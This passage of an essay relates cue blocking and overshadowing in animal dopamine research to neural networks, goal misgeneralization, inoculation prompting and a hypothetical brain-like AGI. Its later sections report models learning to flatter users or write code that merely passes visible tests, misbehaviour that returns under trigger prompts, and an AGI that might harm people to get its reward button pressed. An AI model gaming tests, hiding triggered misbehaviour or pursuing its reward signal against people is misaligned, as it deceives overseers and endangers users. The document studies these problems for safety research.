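Timing also matters because if X starts before A, the start of A produces an error, and X gains value from it. This may explain Kamin's experiment in which a feared noise came on only for the last five seconds of the light. The rats learned about the light as if it had ended when the noise began, perhaps because the start of the noise took the place of the shock.

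### Dopamine neurons and a blocked picture

In ordinary conditioning, a cue that dopamine neurons respond to has been paired with reward many times and has also been followed by prediction errors. Either could explain the response. Blocking separates the two, because the blocked cue and its control are paired with reward equally often and differ only in how surprising the reward was.

*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) used this design with two monkeys. Juice followed picture A but not picture B. The experimenters then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. Finally, they showed X and Y alone, without juice. They recorded from single dopamine neurons as they repeated the experiment with five sets of cues, one of which used sounds for X and Y.

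| Measure | X (blocked) | Y (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent licking in the two seconds after the cue came on alone | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons that responded to this cue only | 0 of 85 | 39 of 85 |
| Neurons that responded to the juice early in compound training | 9 of 38 | 19 of 38 |
| Neurons that fired less when no juice followed the cue alone | 1 of 85 | 30 of 85 |

Of the other neurons, 16 responded to both X and Y and 30 to neither. Thirteen of the 16 had also responded to B before juice ever followed it, so Waelti and colleagues think these neurons were reacting to a resemblance between the cues. The monkeys looked at all four pictures, so they had not failed to notice X.

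The drops in firing fit the signed error in the Rescorla-Wagner model better than the unsigned error in the Pearce-Hall model. When juice failed to follow A, 8 of 10 neurons fired less, and 11 of 13 fired more when it unexpectedly followed B. In the Pearce-Hall model only the size of the error matters, so a missing reward should have the same effect as an unexpected one. Other neurons could still carry an unsigned error.

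The choice of control probably exaggerated the difference between X and Y. The monkeys continued to see B alone without juice throughout compound training, so Y was the only sign that juice would follow B, which gave them an unusually good reason to learn about Y. But the control does not explain why the monkeys hardly licked to X. A more important limitation is that the neurons might have reflected the error without causing any learning.

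### Putting the error back

If the error causes learning, extra dopamine when an expected reward arrives should unblock the added cue. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013) using *optogenetics*, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light delivered by an optical fibre in the brain.

Their rats first had about two weeks of daily sessions in which a 30-second sound signalled that they could collect sugar water from a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. The next day, the experimenters presented the lamp alone and measured how long each rat spent in the port. In a preliminary experiment without stimulation, rats trained this way responded less to the lamp than rats that had started with a different sound, so the procedure produced blocking.

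In the main experiment, 28 rats in three groups all received the blocking treatment.

| Group | Light through the fibre during compound training | Response to the lamp on the first test trial |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | One second as the sugar water arrived | High |
| Unpaired | The same, but between trials | Low |
| No light-sensitive neurons | One second as the sugar water arrived | Low |

The unpaired group shows that the timing of the dopamine was essential, and the third group shows that the light itself did not cause the effect.

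A more valuable reward would also have unblocked the lamp, as a stronger shock did in Kamin's rats. Steinberg and colleagues therefore gave other rats two flavours of sugar water and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, so the stimulation had probably not made the reward more valuable. In another experiment, they stopped delivering the sugar water and stimulated the neurons when it was due. These rats kept returning to the port more than the controls did, and they still did so the next day without stimulation.

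The unblocking result is less solid than its fame suggests. The groups differed clearly on the first test trial, but the difference averaged over all three trials just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the preliminary experiment, the difference was clear over three trials but not on the first alone. The main experiment also had no control group without blocking, so we cannot tell whether the stimulation restored learning fully or only in part.

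The monkeys' neurons produced the error naturally, but the recordings could not show that it caused learning. Dopamine did cause learning in the rats, although the experimenters imposed a signal five to ten times as long as a natural burst. Together the two studies make a good case that a shared error contributes to blocking. They also suggest how cues could share one error. Dopamine neurons project widely, so a single burst can reach the connections of many active cues. An expected reward triggers no burst, so none of those connections receives one.

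### Errors about events with no value

In the standard account, the dopamine signal concerns only the amount of reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in 14 rats that received no reward during the first phase. Neutral cue A always came before neutral cue B, and C always came before D. All four cues caused a peak of dopamine at first. The peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled novelty, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further. When the experimenters then reversed the order of each pair in five other rats, the response to B and D returned at once, although these cues were no newer than before. It also returned in six further rats when B and D swapped places.

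Dopamine can also cause learning of this kind. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, both with and without reward. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not gain value of their own.

Costa and colleagues did not test competition, because only one cue came before each event. The same laboratory had earlier tried blocking with neutral cues. Rats learned that A came before X, and then received A and a new cue together before X. When X later signalled food, the rats showed little sign of expecting food after the new cue. But they did expect food after the new cue if the experimenters had stimulated their dopamine neurons at the start of X.

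This challenge therefore rules out a single error for everything but leaves summed-error competition intact, and that competition seems to apply more widely than the reward account implies. If the brain computes separate errors for different kinds of event, a cue that adds nothing to predicting the amount of reward may still become associated with something else that it predicts better than the other cues do.

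### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a more radical change. Their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), has animals learn by looking back from rewards rather than by predicting what will follow a cue. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before and checks whether a cue preceded rewards more often than chance would explain. In the model, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

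Looking forward and looking back can give very different answers. Suppose a bell rings 100 times and food follows it ten times, but food never comes without the bell. Food follows only 10% of the bells, yet the bell precedes 100% of the food. The animal can get from the second figure to the first with Bayes' rule:

chance of food after a bell = share of food that a bell preceded × (number of foods ÷ number of bells)

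Here that is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different predictions, and report that all of them favoured ANCCR. In the simplest test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew in every mouse, whereas a reward prediction error should have shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. In another test, two cues came one after the other before a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Every mouse learned, although the team's temporal-difference simulation predicted that the mice would learn nothing.

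The Transmitter article, written by a researcher whose group studies temporal-difference learning, argues that these tests ruled out only simple versions of it. It also describes an experiment in which the group used virtual reality to move mice suddenly closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine briefly rose or fell, as it should if it tracks moment-to-moment changes in predicted value. According to the article, ANCCR does not reproduce this result. Jeong and colleagues accept that some version of temporal-difference learning might fit their data, but object that theorists can choose its assumptions so freely that the theory cannot be refuted.

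*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears directly on cue competition. Mice learned that an odour signalled water. Some then received extra water without any signal, while others received extra water signalled by a second odour. The first odour predicted water as well as before in both groups, but only the mice given unsignalled water licked less in response to it and had a smaller dopamine response to it.

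This experiment resembles Rescorla's with tones and shocks, but adds a control group in which a second odour signals the extra water. On a summed-error account, unsignalled water gives the surroundings value, so they compete with the first odour. In the control group, the second odour gains that value instead. An account that works backward from the water to the cues before it does not distinguish the groups as easily, because in both groups the extra water reduces the share that the first odour preceded.

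*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) provides different evidence for the retrospective account. The experimenters trained mice with two tones, each followed by sugar half the time, and then stopped giving sugar after tone A. Mice that heard only tone A in this phase soon stopped licking to it, but relearned within a few trials when the sugar returned. Other mice also heard tone B, which still signaled sugar. They relearned about tone A as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never relearned. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine as the sugar arrived after tone B, the mice kept their memory of tone A.

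The result was much the same when the rewarded tone B trials came days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A. A reward that arrives without a cue therefore seems to weaken the memory of that cue. This is hard to explain with a summed-error rule, which leaves absent cues unchanged, and it suggests that cues can compete even if they never appear together. It might also help explain why Kamin's reversed-order group lost some of its fear of the light.

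Blocking does not decide between the accounts, because Jeong and colleagues report that simulations of ANCCR also produce blocking, unblocking and overexpectation. To produce blocking, the model has to adjust for causes the animal already knows. Looking back from each shock to the cues before it would not be enough, since the light in Kamin's main experiment preceded 8 of 24 shocks, far more than chance. If ANCCR is right, cues still compete, but not because of a summed reward error. The experiment with unsignalled water makes explanations like this, which also reproduce blocking, harder to defend, while the memory experiment shows that the ordinary summed-error rule is at least incomplete.

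### Dopamine when the animal responds

Hennig and colleagues found signs that dopamine affects behaviour immediately, although experimenters usually assume that it acts only through what the animal has learned. On the last day of training, when 14 mice knew the odour well, they licked more on trials where the odour produced more dopamine (an average correlation of 0.33). This might be because the mice smelled the odour less clearly on some trials, which could reduce both dopamine and licking. So the researchers also looked at spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after these peaks, except in the phase where a second odour signalled extra water.

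This doesn't undermine summed-error competition as an account of learning, because in the model that Hennig and colleagues favour, the temporal-difference error still drives learning and also affects responding. But the effect on responding complicates the usual test of blocking. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less to X than to Y, and this may have directly reduced their licking to X, so the difference in licking may overstate the difference in learning. This concern is weaker for the rats, because the experimenters stimulated no neurons on the day of the test. Any extra dopamine the lamp produced that day must have come from earlier learning.

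### Turning down the outcome signal

Blocking can also arise in the cerebellum, without relying on dopamine. A rabbit that hears a tone before a puff of air to its eye learns to blink at the tone. This learning takes place in the cerebellum, which receives the signal of the puff from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. As the rabbit learns, the cerebellum inhibits the olive, so an expected puff produces a weaker signal. In 1998 Kim, Krupa and Thompson used a drug to disrupt this inhibition while rabbits received a second cue along with the tone, and this prevented blocking.

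Fear learning seems to work similarly. A cue for shock makes a rat's brain release opioids, which appear to reduce the effect of the shock. In 2004 Gavan McNally and colleagues found that a drug that prevents opioids from activating their receptors reduced blocking of fear. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning in insects* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) reports blocking in crickets that learned to associate an odour with salt water, an unpleasant outcome.

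When a rabbit or rat already expects an outcome, that expectation weakens the brain's signal of the outcome, so the animal learns less about every cue present without its brain needing to compare the cues with each other. Separate circuits weaken the signals of different outcomes, so a cue could in principle be blocked as a signal for one outcome while the animal learns that it signals another.

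## Do artificial learners show blocking and overshadowing?

Most artificial neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. All the active inputs contribute to one prediction, so they share one error, as cues do in the Rescorla-Wagner model. A single layer trained on squared error follows the delta rule, so it shows blocking and overshadowing in the same way.

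More complicated networks can show the same effects. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) that reproduced blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats gradient descent in general as learning by error correction, but does not regard deep learning as simply a form of association.

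### When the network learns its own features

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the theorist decides what the cues are and how salient each one is. A deep network learns its own features, which are the patterns in the input that its later layers use. A feature that is a little easier to learn can then gain a much larger advantage.

If A and X are both new and A's input is twice as strong, A's contribution in a single layer grows four times as fast. The two therefore split the credit 80 to 20, as in the earlier example of overshadowing. The split is more uneven if each cue acts through two weights that are multiplied together. Each weight then grows in proportion to the other, so a cue learns faster as its weights grow, which widens A's lead. If all the weights start at 0.1 and change in small steps, A ends with 93% of the credit and X with 7%. If they start at 0.01, A ends with 99%. In 2021,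 Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described a similar effect, which they called *gradient starvation*. Features that are easy to learn remove most of the error, so the network learns little about other informative features.

Features in a deep network also overlap, because many inputs use the same weights. After one small training step on AX:

change in the output for X ≈ learning rate × error on AX × overlap between X and AX

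The overlap measures how much changing the weights to alter one output also alters the other. If A and X use separate weights, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If they share weights, training on A alone changes the response to X, so a network may respond to X without having learned about it directly. Soto similarly suggests that a rat afraid of one sound may be somewhat afraid of any sound.

### Blocking inside an attention layer

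Language models can also form associations without changing their weights. When a model reads a text, its *attention* layers connect pieces of the text, and the model can use these connections for the rest of that text. Some attention layers, called linear attention, store the connections in a single grid of numbers. For each association, the layer writes a *key*, which it uses to find the association later, and a *value*, which it should then return.

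Qiao treats the key as the cue, the value as the outcome and the grid as the associative strengths. Plain linear attention adds each pairing to the grid regardless of what is already there, which amounts to the contiguity view. A variant called DeltaNet computes the grid's existing prediction for that key, subtracts it from the value, and stores a fraction of the difference. This is the Rescorla-Wagner equation term for term, except that the outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

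Qiao tested blocking first with the update rules alone and then in small networks with one attention layer. The networks had learned only to associate arbitrary pairs within a context, and their training included no blocking experiments. In the control condition, Qiao presented a different cue before the compound, as Maes and colleagues did in their B+ control.

| Blocking index (0 means no blocking) | DeltaNet | Plain linear attention | Softmax attention |
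|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule alone, 8 A+ trials then 8 AX+ trials | 0.942 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained networks, 4 A+ trials then 4 AX+ trials | 0.259 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

The two rows use different measures, so only the differences within each row are meaningful. In the trained networks, Qiao presented X together with a cue for a different outcome. The network's output should have been close to that other outcome if X had been blocked, and a mixture of the two outcomes if not. A more direct measure, the similarity between the network's output for X alone and the original outcome, gave a smaller but still clear difference of 0.084 against 0.002.

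Softmax attention, the standard type in language models, keeps every earlier piece of text and averages them according to how well they match the current one. It doesn't use a summed error when it stores something, so nothing in its storage process should cause blocking. But it reproduced an effect that the Rescorla-Wagner model cannot explain. When Qiao trained a cue in one context and extinguished it in another, the response returned in the first context. In one-layer networks, this return exceeded what the cue and context would produce separately by 39%. DeltaNet mostly showed no such return, because its rule had overwritten the old association.

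Much of the reduction in DeltaNet's blocking after training came from how it represented compounds. Its key for AX was not the sum of its keys for A and X, so what it had learned about A carried over only partly to AX. When Qiao raised the similarity of the cues' keys from 0.22 to 0.55 (1 means identical), the blocking index fell from 0.259 to 0.170. Soto had predicted weaker blocking between similar cues in animals, and the prediction held in DeltaNet, whose learning rule is known exactly.

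Forgetting weakens blocking too. In Gated DeltaNet, all associations fade a little with each new item. With 10% fading per trial, the index for the rule alone fell from 0.712 after one compound trial to 0.156 after 16, because A lost strength and the resulting error strengthened X. The language model Qwen3-Next uses this type of layer alongside softmax attention, but Qiao did not test blocking in any full-sized model.

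Qiao also tested backward blocking. After AX+ trials, X had a strength of 0.5 in DeltaNet, and further A+ trials did not change it, as the delta rule requires. In MesaNet, an attention layer that refits all the earlier pairs at every step, the A+ trials reduced X's strength to almost zero. When A and X overlapped, training A alone in DeltaNet raised X's strength from 0.5 to as much as 0.78.

These experiments test learning within a context, while the network's weights stay fixed. All these networks, including those with softmax attention, got their weights through gradient descent on a shared error. The absence of blocking in softmax attention is therefore not evidence against cue competition during training.

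### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Competition between features during training can lead a network to rely on the wrong one. An image classifier may identify objects by texture or background because these predict the correct label in its training images, and then fail on images where they don't. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this with a familiar problem in animal research, where a rat solves a task using a cue the experimenter did not intend.

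In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how well such a cue predicted the label. They laid faint textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind had its own texture, and the chance that a photograph carried the matching texture ranged from 10%, no better than guessing, to 100%. They then tested the classifier on images where the object and the texture indicated different labels.

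One set of tests used seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, with only a simple classifier trained on top. When the texture was uninformative in training, the classifier labeled 57% of conflicting images by object and 5% by texture. When the texture always matched the label in training, it labeled 11% by object and 86% by texture. Blurring and otherwise degrading the training images did not help if the texture still predicted the label.

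Removing the texture at test is the closest equivalent to testing X alone. In that test, accuracy was 66% after training with an uninformative texture and 36% after training with a perfectly reliable one. The objects had predicted the label equally well in both cases, so the reliable texture caused the classifier to learn less about them. This is good evidence of overshadowing, although part of the drop in accuracy may come from the change between training and test, as Hull argued about animals.

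Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. The texture matched the object with varying frequency in the first stage and always in the second. For images in which object and texture conflicted, the table gives the percentages in which the networks chose the object and the texture, in that order. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Texture matched in the first stage | Before the second stage | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
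|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 31 / 7 | 5 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
| 50% | 15 / 56 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 100 |
| 75% | 9 / 75 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 100 |
| 100% | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

A texture that predicted well early on became the shortcut, but networks that started without it also learned to use it almost immediately. If learning about the objects first had worked like Kamin's noise training, it should have blocked the texture. But these networks had learned only a little about the objects, so the error was still large when the texture became useful. Kamin's rats likewise learned a good deal about the light when they had had only four noise trials beforehand.

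A task with handwritten digits supports this explanation. Two small networks trained first on images whose texture matched the digit 25% of the time, then for one epoch on texture-biased images. When texture and digit conflicted, the attention-based network still chose the digit in 95% of images, while the convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, chose it in 63%. Good early learning can therefore offer some protection, at least for a while. But classifiers usually learn from the gap between the correct label and the probability they give it, and this gap never quite reaches zero, so a blocked feature can keep gaining influence for as long as training continues.

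### Which part of a goal does an agent learn to pursue?

A similar problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

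The coin and the end of the level had both predicted reward perfectly, like two cues in a compound, and the agent seems to have learned mainly about the end of the level. But to call this overshadowing, we would need to compare this agent with agents for which only the coin predicted reward. The result also leaves open whether the agent failed to learn about the coin or learned about it but did not act on it.

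Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary training allows a learner to end up with the wrong goal. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, and training stops once the mouse's average score is within 1% of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner can meet that condition. Training therefore permits the wrong goal, but which goal the mouse learns depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to learn.

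Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the corner stops predicting reward. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization within the range of mazes available. In their experiments, existing versions were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes but still sometimes failed.

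Brown and Young (2026) ran an experiment much closer to Kamin's in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a different object. Finally, they gave each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. When the two training goals shared a feature, it partly blocked the second goal's new feature, which the agents came to value much less than when the goals had nothing in common.

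Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training changes these values in proportion to the summed error, the gap between a target and the current sum. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero and all features are equally salient.

| First goal, then second goal | Final value of red | Final value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 |
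| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 0.5 when the cross appears, so red and the cross share the remaining 0.5. Blocking is incomplete because red had earlier shared credit with the diamond. The diamond keeps its value of 0.5 even though it no longer brings reward. The real agents likewise kept valuing features of their first goal.

Unlike in this example, the agents learned about some features much more easily than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In the version of the model fitted to their choices, the learning rate was 8.9 for a cross and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. On those rates alone, about 15% of the value of a black cross would go to its colour.

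Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with networks losing some of their ability to learn as training continues. But a general loss would not explain why a shared feature made such a difference, because agents whose two goals had nothing in common had just as much earlier training. The order of training had only a modest influence overall, which is a better reason for caution. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well (an error of 0.153 compared with 0.151), while one that ignored the first stage did much worse (0.204). Brown and Young also used only one kind of network and trained each agent once.

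### Giving a prompt the credit

In 2025 two groups found a way to use something like blocking. Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, training it further on examples of the answers they want, but the examples may also teach it a trait they do not want. With *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

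Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits, but when the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English when the instruction was absent, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

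This is close to Kamin's account of blocking. The instruction corresponds to the noise, since it already predicts the Spanish answer, and the ordinary features of a request correspond to the light. Unlike the light, which was new, the ordinary features were there all along. In that respect, the method more closely resembles the experiment by Hennig and colleagues in which a second odour signalled extra water and so kept the surroundings from gaining value.

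If the likeness is real, instructions that produce the trait more strongly before training should work better. A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested this with traits such as excessive agreement with the user and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction produced the trait beforehand correlated with how well it worked in training, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts cannot alone explain the effect.

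Tan and colleagues came even closer to Kamin's design by creating the first association themselves. They trained a smaller model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in Spanish capitals, with one of these sentences in front. The Bob sentence reduced general learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The Alice sentence had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals, although the model had learned that association too.

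The fifth case in Wichers and colleagues' study fits less well. None of their instructions made the untrained model write code that merely passed the tests, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but the instructions still reduced this behaviour after training. Putting an example of such code in the prompt also worked well with another model, even though the example had not elicited the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that inoculation prompts often fail to produce the unwanted trait before training. In these cases the instruction may become associated with the behaviour during training and weaken the association that ordinary features would otherwise gain, which would be overshadowing.

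Blocking also leaves the first cue as powerful as before, and an inoculation prompt likewise keeps its power to trigger bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. This kind of training can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Using inoculation prompts during training prevented this in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour returned when the prompt was used again. It also returned with harmless prompts of a similar form, and even with prompts that meant the opposite.

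Animals generalise from a trained cue to similar ones, and something comparable may happen inside these models. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived the behaviour most strongly produced internal activity most like that of the inoculation prompt. Similarity of internal activity predicted the revival better than similarity of wording did.

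A cue in the training data can have the same effect as a prompt the developers add. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but 9% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. This resembles the relative validity effect, because fish predicted poison perfectly, while the word "recipe" would have predicted it poorly.

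In ordinary blocking, the prompt would keep the association it already had, but training can also strengthen that association. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark situations in which a model could misbehave. After fine-tuning, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with one that described its surroundings as a quarantine. The increase depended on the fine-tuning, so the model had learned more about such prompts during training. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misbehaviour when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but neither change removed it.

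## Which concept would a brain-like AGI come to value when its reward fires?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed how the brain gives value to some of the concepts active when a reward arrives, and he expects a brain-like AGI to work similarly. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes such an AGI as a version of *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning* that nobody has invented yet. The model is the world-model, the actor proposes thoughts and plans, and the critic is the value function that rates them.

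### Two subsystems and a slice of cake

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, is of little use at birth and learns throughout life. It builds the world-model by predicting what the senses will detect next. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows largely inborn rules. It supplies rewards and triggers reactions such as crying and salivating. It can detect sweetness or pain but has no concept of a colleague or a birthday. In an AGI, human programmers would write this part, including the reward function.

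Each brain learns its own concepts, so genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a birthday. Byrnes thinks the brain handles this with learned predictors, which he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for crying, from the person's current thought. The brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts *valence*, how good or bad a thought is overall, and serves as the brain's value function. The brain keeps and acts on thoughts with high valence and drops those with low valence.

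In his main example, Byrnes eats a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, for the first time. As he lifts the fork, he may believe that the cake will be good, but his Thought Assessors predict only a mild reaction. His brainstem then responds to the taste much more strongly than they predicted. The Steering Subsystem sends correction signals that update the Thought Assessors, so that the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" now predicts sweetness, salivation and high valence. From then on, both the thought of the cake and a plan to get some appeal to him.

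According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a Thought Assessor may start with inputs from many neurons, keep those that help it predict its signal, and weaken its connections to the rest. The article describes some evidence for the wider theory. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, as we would expect if a brain trains many separate predictors. But Byrnes has not worked out all the biology or the algorithms, and testing the theory would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

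### Whatever is active gets the credit

As a first approximation, Byrnes says that whatever thought is active when the reward signal arrives gets the credit. The process is automatic and not very intelligent. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may end up crediting hard work or a lucky pair of underwear, depending on which they were thinking about.

The exact moment of learning matters. A man who is punched in the back while thinking about a television show does not come to expect back pain whenever he thinks of the show. Byrnes suggests that the pain first pulls the man's attention to his back, and that his Thought Assessors learn a moment later, when he is no longer thinking about the show.

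In a discussion of Byrnes's 2024 article *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone raised the harder case of a person who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement. The person is looking at the bike as well as the spider, but surely doesn't come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the bike, the basement and the dim light each become weak evidence of danger, probably too weak to notice when the person sees a different bike somewhere else. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, the connection with bikes would grow until the person noticed it.

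A shared error produces the same pattern. Suppose an AGI receives a reward of 1 for helping each of ten people once. Two concepts are active each time, "helping" and the concept of that particular person, each with a learning rate of 0.2. "Helping" gains value on every occasion and reaches 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. The concept of the first person gains 0.20, but the concept of the tenth gains only 0.03, because by then "helping" already predicts most of the reward. Varied training therefore favours the concept shared by all the rewarded occasions.

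Byrnes also says that credit assignment has a "Finders Keepers" characteristic. Once the Thought Assessors predict a signal accurately, no error remains and they stop assigning credit. The first good predictor therefore stays in place even if another would do just as well, although a better one can still displace it. He thinks this is related to blocking, and his reasoning also works only if all the active concepts share one prediction error.

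### Treating concepts as cues

To apply the conditioning models to an AGI, we need an equivalent for each of their terms.

| In conditioning | In a brain-like AGI |
|---|---|
| Cue | A concept that is active in the current thought |
| Outcome | Reward |
| Associative strength | How much the concept adds to the valence of a thought |
| Salience | How strongly the concept is active |
| Summed error | Actual valence minus the valence that the value function predicted |

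These equivalents are only approximate, because an AGI can activate a concept by thinking about it, while a rat cannot switch on the experimenter's light. In Byrnes's model, daydreaming about cake does not extinguish its appeal, even though no cake arrives. Unless the Steering Subsystem has evidence of its own, such as a taste or a pain, it uses the value function's guess as the correct value, so an idle thought produces little or no error.

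Salience affects only how fast a cue gains strength, but in a value function built like a single-layer network, a concept's activation affects both how fast it gains strength and how much it contributes to the predicted reward. Suppose three concepts are active at strengths of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 whenever a reward of 1 arrives. After learning, they contribute 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64 to the prediction, a more uneven split than their activations suggest. But if the AGI later thinks about the weakest concept as vividly as the strongest, that concept contributes 0.21 instead of 0.07. How much the AGI values something would then depend partly on how vividly it is thinking about it.

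Valence also doesn't fully determine what an agent does. In a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, one participant accepts that a person's critic estimates how good things seem to that person at the time, but doubts that this helps much to align AI with human values. Another agrees that the critic doesn't fully determine human behaviour. The calculations below therefore concern what the AGI finds appealing, but its actions would also depend on which plans it thinks of.

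### Help, a smile and a button

Suppose an AGI helps someone, the person smiles, and a watching supervisor shows approval by pressing a button that delivers a reward of 1. Three concepts are active at that moment: "the person was helped", "the person smiled" and "the button was pressed". The designers want the AGI to value the first.

If all three concepts are new and equally active, the Rescorla-Wagner model gives each a third of the value. They are unlikely to be equally active, because the help may have happened some time ago, while the button press coincides with the reward. In the table, "equal" means each concept has a learning rate of 0.1, and "unequal" means the rates are 0.1 for the help, 0.2 for the smile and 0.3 for the button.

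| Which concepts are active when reward arrives | Helped | Smiled | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the start, equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three from the start, unequal | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "Helped" alone until fully learned, then all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Helped" alone for 10 rewards, then all three, unequal | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| "Smiled" alone for 10 rewards, then all three, unequal | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
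| "Helped" and "smiled" until fully learned, then all three, unequal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Ten early rewards for helping raise its value from 0.17 to 0.71, even though it is the least active of the three concepts. Ten early rewards for smiles instead leave helping with almost no value. The order in which the AGI learns can therefore matter more than how strongly each concept is active, although order had only a modest effect on Brown and Young's maze agents.

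The values in each row add up to 1, so in ordinary training all these AGIs would predict the same reward and might behave the same way. They would differ when a plan involves some of the three concepts without the others. With the values in the second row, a plan in which the person smiles and the button goes down, but nobody is helped, is worth 0.83. The AGI would prefer this plan to helping whenever the effort or lost opportunities involved in helping reduced its value by more than 0.17. With the values in the fourth row, the same plan is worth only 0.29.

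In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways for this to go wrong. *Outer alignment* fails when the reward function rewards something other than what the designers want, and *inner alignment* fails when the value function's rating of a plan doesn't match the reward the plan would bring. An AGI that valued only the button would be perfectly inner-aligned, because pressing the button does bring the reward, and Byrnes warns that such an AGI might torture people until they pressed it. An AGI that valued only helping would overestimate its reward whenever the supervisor was looking away, so its inner alignment would be imperfect by his definition, even though this is the AGI the designers had hoped for. Blocking could help produce such an AGI by protecting an early value from a reward function that is slightly wrong.

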